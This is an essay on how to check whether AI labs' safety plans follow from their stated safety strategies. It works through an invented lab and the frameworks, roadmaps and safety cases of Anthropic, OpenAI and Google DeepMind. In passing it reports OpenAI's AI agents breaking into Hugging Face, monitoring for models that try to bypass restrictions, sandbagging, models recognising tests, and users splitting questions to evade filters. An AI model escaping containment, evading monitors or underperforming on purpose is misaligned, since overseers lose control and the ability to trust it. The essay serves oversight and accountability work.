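# Checking whether AI labs' safety plans follow from their stated safety strategy

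## What a consistency check asks

A consistency check tests whether an AI lab's safety plan follows from its safety strategy. The safety strategy is the lab's general account of what could go wrong with advanced AI and why its approach should prevent it. The safety plan consists of the concrete commitments, dated goals and tests that the lab publishes for carrying out the strategy. These labs build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they write mostly about catastrophic dangers: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

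A lab's safety strategy and safety plan often share a document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post on how the company trains and releases its models, contains some of each. Its strategy is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. Its plan's requirements include a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release. A consistency check tests whether concrete requirements like these reviews are the ones that a general idea like defence in depth calls for.

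### Safety frameworks since 2023

Most safety plans centre on a safety framework, a published policy in which a lab links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Earlier promises lacked that link. In July 2023, seven companies agreed voluntary commitments with the White House, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how the results would affect the decision to release a model.

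Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and the start-up Magic with its own in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

The idea spread through a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework and define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

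The updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and that first proposed such policies. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for some signatories of the commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR found measures against misuse of a released model in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

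Labs also revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model named Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. A reviewer therefore has to state which version a finding concerns.

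### Three questions about one plan

The managers of Calder, an invented lab, believe that AI models may soon be able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Their strategy is to test each model for this ability before release and, if a model has it, to put a filter between that model and its users. The filter works only while the model runs on Calder's computers. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the filter, so Calder must also prevent that theft.

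This strategy works only if three key assumptions are true: the tests detect the ability, the filter stops determined users, and nobody steals the weights. Calder then publishes a plan with one item of each common kind.

| Kind of item | What it is | Calder's item |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A defined level of model ability at which the lab requires stronger safeguards | The model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon |
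| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do, or of how well a safeguard holds | Before each release, novices attempt planning tasks with and without the model |
| Safeguard | A measure that makes harm less likely or less severe | A filter on requests and answers about dangerous biology |
| Commitment | A promise to act in a certain way, often under a stated condition | Calder will not release a model above the threshold without the filter |
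| Milestone | A goal with a target date | By 30 June, outside testers have spent 1,000 hours on the filter and found no general way round it |

Real thresholds and milestones look much like these. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of its outside bug hunters. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

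A consistency check tests whether a lab's plan follows from its strategy. Calder's plan does not, because nothing in the table addresses the theft of weights. The strategy's claim about weight theft is a gap, meaning a claim that no commitment, milestone or evaluation supports.

Compliance is whether a lab did what its plan says. If Calder ran the trials, switched on the filter and met the June date, it complied fully. Adequacy is whether the strategy and plan, if carried out, would keep risk acceptably low. Calder's would not if a competent thief could copy the weights. Under these assumptions, Calder passes on compliance but fails on adequacy and consistency.

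Suppose Calder now adds a commitment to guard the weights, which makes its plan consistent. Under commercial pressure, it breaks the plan by releasing a model a month before the filter is ready. The plan would have failed even if Calder had followed it, because users have learned to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces that the filter never processes together. Calder now passes the consistency check, but it did not follow its plan, and the plan would not have worked.

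A plan can also be adequate while failing on both consistency and compliance, though this case is stranger. Suppose the plan that leaves the weights unprotected also said that Calder will remove dangerous biology from its training data, which its strategy never mentions. If the removal worked so well that even a stolen model would be useless to a novice, the plan would keep the risk low as long as Calder carried it out. But the plan would not follow from Calder's strategy, which relies on filters and secure weights. If Calder then skipped the removal on a hurried training run, it would fail on compliance too.

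Writers on AI governance already distinguish compliance with a safety framework from the framework's adequacy. Under the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and, separately, "their adherence to that framework". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews.

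Consistency has had less attention as a separate question. The nearest precedent is one of the 21 indicators in Alaga and colleagues' rubric, "causal pathways", which covers whether a clear and logically consistent route leads from a framework's threat models, thresholds and evaluations to an acceptable level of risk. Another indicator covers whether the company gives its reasons for each commitment. But the rubric also requires the pathways to rest on reasonable assumptions, and whether they do is a question of adequacy. In a consistency check, the reviewer takes the lab's assumptions as given and examines what the lab has done about them.

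### What "follows from" means

A plan does not follow from a strategy as a theorem follows from axioms. Many different plans could carry out Calder's strategy equally well. The relation is looser, and it holds when a plan meets three conditions:

1. Every key assumption in the strategy has at least one item in the plan that supports it.
2. Every item in the plan serves a purpose stated in the strategy.
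3. No item in the plan contradicts the strategy.

An item supports an assumption if carrying it out would help make the assumption true, or would show the lab if the assumption were false. Better locks on Calder's servers would help make the assumption about theft true, and a staged break-in by hired experts would show the lab if it were false.

An item without a stated purpose is usually a minor fault. Calder's removal of dangerous biology from its training data may be an excellent measure whose reason nobody wrote down, in which case the reviewer would ask the lab for the reason. But if a plan contains many such items, the lab may be following a different strategy from the one it published.

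Contradictions are harder to excuse than omissions. If one of Calder's milestones were to give its weights to fifty university groups by December, the plan would contradict the strategy's assumption that only Calder holds the weights. Adding more items to the plan would not fix this, so Calder would have to drop the milestone or change the strategy.

Support also comes in degrees. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a lab that slows down alone merely falls behind less careful rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accepted most of this argument and reasoned that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation. They judged that its efforts "lag behind what its own logic suggests", though they allowed for the difficult political climate.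 Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund's criticism has the form of a consistency finding because it starts from Anthropic's own premise, but the finding is weak because neither side has said how much advocacy would be enough.

### Vague strategies

Suppose Calder replaced its strategy with "We will develop AI responsibly, with safeguards in proportion to the risk." The filter would fit this strategy, but if Calder considered the risk low, having no filter would also fit, as would giving the weights away. Nearly any plan would pass, because the sentence contains no definite assumption to support and almost nothing to contradict.

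Consistency therefore means little unless the strategy rules out some plausible plans. A reviewer can check this by listing, say, ten plans that a lab in Calder's position might plausibly have adopted and counting how many the strategy excludes. A pass is worth reporting if the strategy excludes eight of them, but uninformative if it excludes none, because the real plan was then bound to pass.

Parts of OpenAI's post do rule out some plans. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, as the only way to contain highly capable models. It also states that, for now, the responsible course is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Any reader could see that a plan allowing a training run on the open internet would contradict that position.

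Vague plans cause a separate problem, since a reviewer cannot match an item to an assumption without knowing what the item commits the lab to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The researchers concluded that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell whether it has kept its commitments.

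The percentages deserve some caution because the scoring standard comes from industries with decades of practice, the scoring involves judgement, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would still score only 54%. But the observation about wording does not depend on the scores, and anyone can confirm it by reading the frameworks.

Labs have reasons for loose wording. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to regard detailed requirements for distant capability levels as "overly rigid". But a lab can admit what it doesn't know and still rule out specific actions. For example, Calder could write that it does not know how well its filter will hold up, but will withhold the model if testers defeat the filter within 1,000 hours.

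### What outsiders can see

People outside a lab can usually see its documents but not its decisions. Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the staff who implement a framework and almost everyone else, including customers, governments and rival labs, but also senior managers, board members and many of the lab's other employees. To judge compliance thoroughly, a reviewer would want internal reports, staff interviews, and access to monitoring systems and code. Adequacy is even harder to judge because it depends on how safeguards will perform against threats that may not exist yet. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their own criteria are difficult to measure objectively.

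A consistency check needs only the published text, so a reviewer can do it before the lab has acted on any of it. A careful reader could have told Calder about the unprotected weights on the day the plan came out, when Calder could have fixed the problem by adding an item to the plan. The check cannot show what Calder's staff did afterwards, or whether the filter works.

The reviewer works in a fixed order, first collecting the documents in which the lab sets out its strategy and plan, then restating the strategy as claims that could turn out to be false. Next, the reviewer uses a tracing table to link each claim to the commitments, milestones and evaluations meant to support it, with empty cells showing the gaps. The reviewer then checks whether an outsider could tell if the lab had kept each commitment, and whether each evaluation measures what the strategy relies on. After that, the reviewer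 compares the plan's dates and resources with the lab's own forecasts of how fast AI will advance. If the lab has changed the plan, the reviewer looks for a reason that fits the strategy. Finally, the reviewer reports each mismatch with the lab's explanation of it.

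## How labs lay out their safety plans

Each of the three main labs spreads its safety plan across a safety framework, a system card or similar document for each major model, and various posts and essays, which may contain stricter promises than the framework. A reviewer has to collect all of these and work out how they connect, because a promise in one document often takes effect only when the lab records a finding in another.

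### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the central document in the company's safety plan. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main table gives Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the whole industry for each of four capability thresholds. A shortened version follows.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
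|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters and limits on access | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
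| Models with wide access and some autonomy could plausibly carry out sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk in risk reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

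Anthropic's plan and its recommendation differ most visibly in the row on novel weapons. There it recommends security roughly at RAND SL4, a level that the research institute RAND defined as enough to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as foreign intelligence agencies. For itself, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as today's, applied to more kinds of use. Williams and Freund cite the SL4 recommendation as an example of a measure that Anthropic now presents as a recommendation for everyone. The two columns stand side by side, so a reader can see how far Anthropic's promises fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

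An appendix to the policy turns some of the recommendations into commitments, depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that nobody else will soon build a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

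Anthropic says in a footnote that the column on its own plan is an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, so the reviewer has to follow each entry to its source. Many entries lead to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page where Anthropic sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and policy. Most of the goals have target dates.

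Anthropic updates the Roadmap more often than the policy, so the two can become inconsistent. In October 2026, Anthropic retired the Roadmap's alignment goal "in its current form", but the July table still lists systematic alignment assessments as something Anthropic will do. Anthropic reports that it still assesses its models this way, but it is unclear whether the table still commits it to do so. Within the Roadmap, the goals date from 19 October 2026, but the heading of a later section, on the safeguards Anthropic expects to have as its models improve, is dated 22 February.

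The risk reports connect these documents to what happened. Under Anthropic's policy, a report comes out every three to six months and covers all publicly released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. In each report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed any threshold in the table and whether it meets the matching standard. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, list missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, and describe notable cases where its safeguards departed from those in the previous report. Because of this last requirement, two consecutive reports are more useful together than either is alone.

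A finding can also appear outside this set of documents. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements by Anthropic. In a system card dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold for automated research, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a filing with the US securities regulator the next day, it announced its determination that "we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. The policy's definition allows for this because it counts a doubled rate of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

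Someone who had read only the system card would still have misunderstood where the company stood. Several duties in the policy apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. But the filing is about future models, so a reviewer should ask Anthropic which of those duties it now considers to be in force. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement of 5 November in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, which may answer this question.

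Essays by a lab's leaders may belong in the collection too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, devotes a section to the company's voluntary actions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced two changes. The company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of that training from November to January. These are concrete commitments, so they form part of the safety plan. But the two rules that protect the policy don't cover essays. The Board must approve any change to the policy, and Anthropic must record the change in a public log.

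### OpenAI

OpenAI organises its framework by type of danger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which summarises version 2, lists three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

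OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Dangers that do not yet meet all five criteria go into Research Categories, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. In version 2 these included undermining safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. So a reviewer won't find High and Critical thresholds for every danger OpenAI worries about.

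OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets out who decides which safeguards to use. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for each case. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

An outsider can follow OpenAI's handling of its model Astra from the definition of a threshold to the test result to the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems without human help. In August 2026, after early tests, OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra. Before making a final classification, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring, and said that it would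 ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 instead divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment to its own staff, and external deployment. It groups OpenAI's protections into four layers, whose importance changes with the stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and systems, alignment and system-level controls matter more.

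The research stage has the most concrete rules. OpenAI limits what a model can do inside its sandbox, runs the work on virtual machines (computers simulated in software), and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the internal stage, according to the same report, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code, while OpenAI watches in real time for attempts to bypass restrictions or leak data.

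The framework organizes safeguards by what a model can do, and the post organizes them by stage of development, so a reviewer has to read the two together. The reviewer can draw a grid with capability levels down one side and stages along the other, then fill in what OpenAI requires in each box. For a Critical model in research, for example, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development, and the post describes a sandbox and monitoring that might meet this requirement. An empty box would mean either that OpenAI thinks no safeguard is necessary there or that it has not said whether one is.

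The wording also differs. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, while in the post OpenAI writes that decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. The post could cover a wider set of decisions, many too small for such a review, but an outsider cannot tell which ones the group must see. The new version of the framework that OpenAI was writing in August might settle this, so it is the first thing to look for when checking OpenAI's plan.

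In May 2026, OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At the time, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into its rules on model behaviour and product use. Its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers a closely related danger, harmful manipulation, so a reviewer who skipped it could report a gap that does not exist. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its policy. Reviewers need to check the documents themselves because secondary accounts can be wrong. In August 2026, Help Net Security still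 listed harmful persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's risk areas.

### Google DeepMind and other labs

Google DeepMind divides its safety plan between a general framework and reports on individual models. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The third version, from September 2025, set these thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also included a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind describes its broader strategy in a separate paper from April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

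Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level to get advance notice, and tests whether a model has reached that threshold. If it has, the company draws up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the three main labs, quotes the rule that bodies such as the "Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council" then review and approve the plan. Google DeepMind reports test results in a model card, and in November 2025 it also published a separate report under the framework for Gemini 3 Pro. Each capability level has a name, such as "Cyber Uplift Level 1", so a reader can search for it in both the framework and a model's report.

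Other companies rely more on a single document. Meta's framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes. Meta promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of them and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 set numerical limits, such as a rate of dishonest answers below 50% on a public test called MASK. A limit like this is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't show that a model is safe, since the model could still lie in 49% of cases. In any lab's framework, a reviewer can start by looking for the features that METR found in three early policies: conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests before, during and after release, and some plan for outside or board oversight. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build these documents into reporting requirements, which gives them more legal weight.

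### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would use safety cases, and Google DeepMind's framework calls for safety case reviews before the company launches models that have reached a relevant capability level. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests it could also inform decisions about internal use.

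Calder, the invented lab with the biology filter, could build a safety case in three steps.

1. **Claim.** Calder states what it wants to show: "Offering this model to the public on our website will not make it significantly more likely that a novice produces a known biological weapon." The claim names the system, the use and the acceptable level of risk.
2. **Argument.** Calder divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up. A novice could get dangerous help either by using the website or by obtaining a stolen copy of the model. So the main claim holds if the filter stops people on the website and if nobody steals the weights.
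3. **Evidence.** Calder supports each smaller claim with results. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on the filter and found no general way round it. Hired experts staged a break-in and failed to reach the weights.

This layout lets a critic find exactly where the reasoning fails. For example, if a Calder employee could sell access to an unfiltered copy that staff use for research, both smaller claims would still be true, but the main claim would not follow, because the argument missed a third way of getting help. The fault would be in the evidence if the testers had only typed in whole questions, because a critic could then learn little from their 1,000 hours of testing about users who split a question into innocent-looking pieces.

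A safety case also makes consistency much easier to check. The smaller claims in Calder's case are the key assumptions of its strategy, and the evidence shows which evaluation is supposed to support each one. If Calder had written this case before publishing its plan, it would have noticed that it had no evidence for the claim about stolen weights.

Real cases have more levels. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across its behaviour in general without Anthropic knowing. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. None of the four goes further than "unlikely", and two go only as far as "somewhat unlikely".

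Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds that a model has such a hidden fault, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is faulty. Four independent pieces would reduce the probability of a fault to about 1%. If all four came from the same tests, they would count as one piece, and the probability would fall only to 25%. A reviewer of Claim 3 should therefore check whether its evidence is independent, for instance whether the experience with earlier models and the latest alignment assessment depend on similar tests.

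The main objection to safety cases is that a team trying to show its system is safe will tend to choose tests the system passes and stop when the argument looks complete. Calder's engineers, for example, would naturally test the filter with the kind of question they built it to catch. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases in older industries, and she prefers methods that begin by looking for ways a system could cause harm.

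The usual reply is independent challenge, which means asking people who did not write the case to find what is wrong with it. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

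Labs can do some of this work themselves. Anthropic includes a section on how its misalignment argument might fail, for example because models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research sandboxes. Both labs are looking for problems, which partly answers the objection. But they still choose where to look, so these practices cannot replace an outsider who is free to pick different tests and publish the results. Anthropic's report also includes a review of the chapter by its own AI model, Claude, but that cannot replace an outsider either.

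### Features that help an outsider

Five features of a published plan do most to make a consistency check possible.

| Feature | Check it permits | Which labs have it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit links between documents | Follow a threshold to its safeguard and then to a test result | Anthropic, through its risk reports; OpenAI and Google DeepMind, through model-level reports that use the framework's categories |
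| Dated goals | See whether the lab met a goal on time, and whether the date fits its forecasts | Anthropic, in its Roadmap |
| Archived versions | Compare old and new wording | Anthropic, for both policy and goals; OpenAI, in part |
| Marked redactions | Identify conclusions that rest on hidden evidence | Anthropic, in its risk reports |
| Firm commitments kept apart from aspirations | Hold the lab to what it promised and no more | Anthropic and OpenAI, each in part |

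Neither version 2 of OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has dated goals like those in the Roadmap. Readers can check whether these labs apply the right safeguard when a model reaches a threshold, but they have fewer ways to tell whether the labs are preparing for that threshold in time.

Archives are most useful when they record changes, the reasons for them, and how confident the lab was at the start, as well as the old text. Anthropic lists earlier versions of its policy with redlines, copies that mark every change. Its archive of former goals also includes its initial confidence in meeting them. For the goal of matching its bug hunters, Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" and described the report it would use to judge success, so a reviewer can apply the standard it set beforehand. OpenAI gives less detail, but version 2 of its framework has a section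 on why the company changed it.

Redactions need more than a general notice. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to aim to give a brief reason. The Roadmap has only one note saying that Anthropic has removed some material, so readers cannot tell which goals are incomplete. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's outside review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish conceded that Anthropic "redacted a lot" from METR's work on the speed of AI progress and that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk.

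Anthropic tries to separate commitments from goals, but its policy sometimes blurs them. The introduction says that Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". Yet the footnote to the table describes the company's column as a summary of commitments, and the row on automated research says that Anthropic "will" complete ambitious security projects that come from the Roadmap. If Anthropic missed one of those goals, someone who had read only the table would think it had broken a commitment, even though the introduction treats the goal as a target. The fairest approach is to classify each entry by the document it comes from, so that a Roadmap goal still counts as a goal when the table words it more firmly.

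OpenAI's plan poses a different difficulty because the company's leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient. The rule itself is firm, since OpenAI states that High models "must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. A reviewer can record the rule as a commitment, then look in the system card for why leadership thought the safeguards were enough.

If a lab keeps no archive, METR's collection of company policies can supply some of the missing documents. The reviewer should save dated copies of posts and essays on the day of the check, because a company can edit a web page without leaving a record of the earlier text.

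## Stating the strategy as claims that can be tested

Once a reviewer has collected a lab's documents, the next job is to reduce the strategy to a short list of claims, each of which could turn out to be false. Labs rarely publish such a list. They mix predictions, hopes and descriptions of current research, and they leave out steps that seem obvious to their own staff. The reviewer turns this material into claims in four steps:

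1. Decide which documents count as the lab's strategy, and rank them by authority and date.
2. Copy out what the lab claims about the risk, about its method for reducing the risk, and about the conditions under which the method works or the lab would change course.
3. Fill in any step that the argument needs but the lab has not stated, and mark it as the reviewer's inference.
4. Write beside each claim what observation would count against it.

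Four to six claims are usually enough. A much longer list often means that the reviewer has started copying out the plan.

### Theory of change

Programme evaluators, who study whether things like job-training schemes work, often start from a programme's theory of change. This sets out the steps from an activity to its intended outcome, and the assumption behind each step. For example, a scheme might teach welding so that trainees find better jobs and earn more, which assumes that local employers need welders. If they don't, even excellent teaching won't raise trainees' incomes.

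Calder's strategy also relies on a chain of claims. Its filter blocks dangerous questions, so a novice gets no help from Calder's model, so the novice fails to build a weapon. The last step holds only if the novice can't get help elsewhere, such as from a rival's unfiltered model. Calder might reply that it only meant to avoid adding to the danger. That would be a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a lab's models add to what other developers' models already pose. A rival's unfiltered model would refute the claim that Calder stops novices from building weapons, but not the claim about marginal risk, so the reviewer has to find out which claim Calder is making.

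Anthropic set out its theory of change in February 2026, in the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy. Under one part of it, when a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards, then use its evidence about the model to persuade governments and other companies to act. This could work only if tests showed clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic reported that they often did not. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

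Because Anthropic had described the chain, readers can see which link failed. Anthropic judged that other links had held, since the policy pushed its own staff to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. A reviewer should treat these self-assessments with some care. The timing of the rivals' frameworks is weak evidence that Anthropic's caused them, because METR was promoting the same idea and governments were asking for such policies.

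### Evaluability

Evaluators sometimes find that a programme is too poorly defined to evaluate. In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, developed a check called evaluability assessment. Before anyone pays for a full evaluation, evaluators ask whether the programme has clear goals, whether its activities could plausibly achieve them, and whether the evidence needed for the evaluation can be obtained. If not, they advise the managers to define the programme better first.

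A reviewer of a safety plan can ask whether the lab has published a strategy in its own name, whether the strategy's claims are definite enough to rule out some plans, and whether anyone could obtain evidence against those claims.

It is best to ask the last two questions about each claim separately, because one document can contain both vague and definite claims. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states that the company works to develop AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals". Almost any plan would fit this. The same section also states that humans must be able to intervene and switch off capabilities even when AI systems can copy themselves. A single incident could show that they can't. The reviewer would mark the first claim "not testable as written" and keep the second.

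### Ranking the documents

Documents that bind the lab, such as a board-approved framework or a filing with a securities regulator, have the most authority. Strategy statements in the lab's name come next, followed by research papers and technical blogs by its staff, and then by personal essays. If two documents of the same rank conflict, the newer one prevails. A newer document does not override an older one of higher rank, though it may be a sign that the lab is about to change its policy.

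Authors often indicate how official a document is. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a checklist of what the company would need to accomplish and warned that "Nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) asked readers to treat his account of the original goals of such policies as his own thinking. In *Hello World*, the researchers who run OpenAI's alignment blog say that they write for other researchers. These sources can help a reviewer understand a strategy, but each company's official statements take precedence.

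Google DeepMind's strategy paper is harder to classify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) has thirty authors and is presented as Google DeepMind's approach, but it is also described in the text as exploratory and as a "research agenda". It seems fair to treat it as a company statement about what could go wrong and how to prevent it, but not as a promise to use every technique it covers.

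People outside a lab may already have relied on such a ranking. In a comment on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one critic recalled his conversations with Anthropic employees about whether the company had promised not to advance AI capabilities. He wrote that they almost always contrasted any such vague promises with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment. This is one person's recollection, but it supports giving the policy more weight than informal assurances.

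### Writing the claims

Each claim should keep the qualifications that the lab attached to it. For example, OpenAI wrote that on its view of AI progress, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", but also that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might keep the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, 2026). The halt fits the full claim, but would seem to contradict the first part if it were quoted alone.

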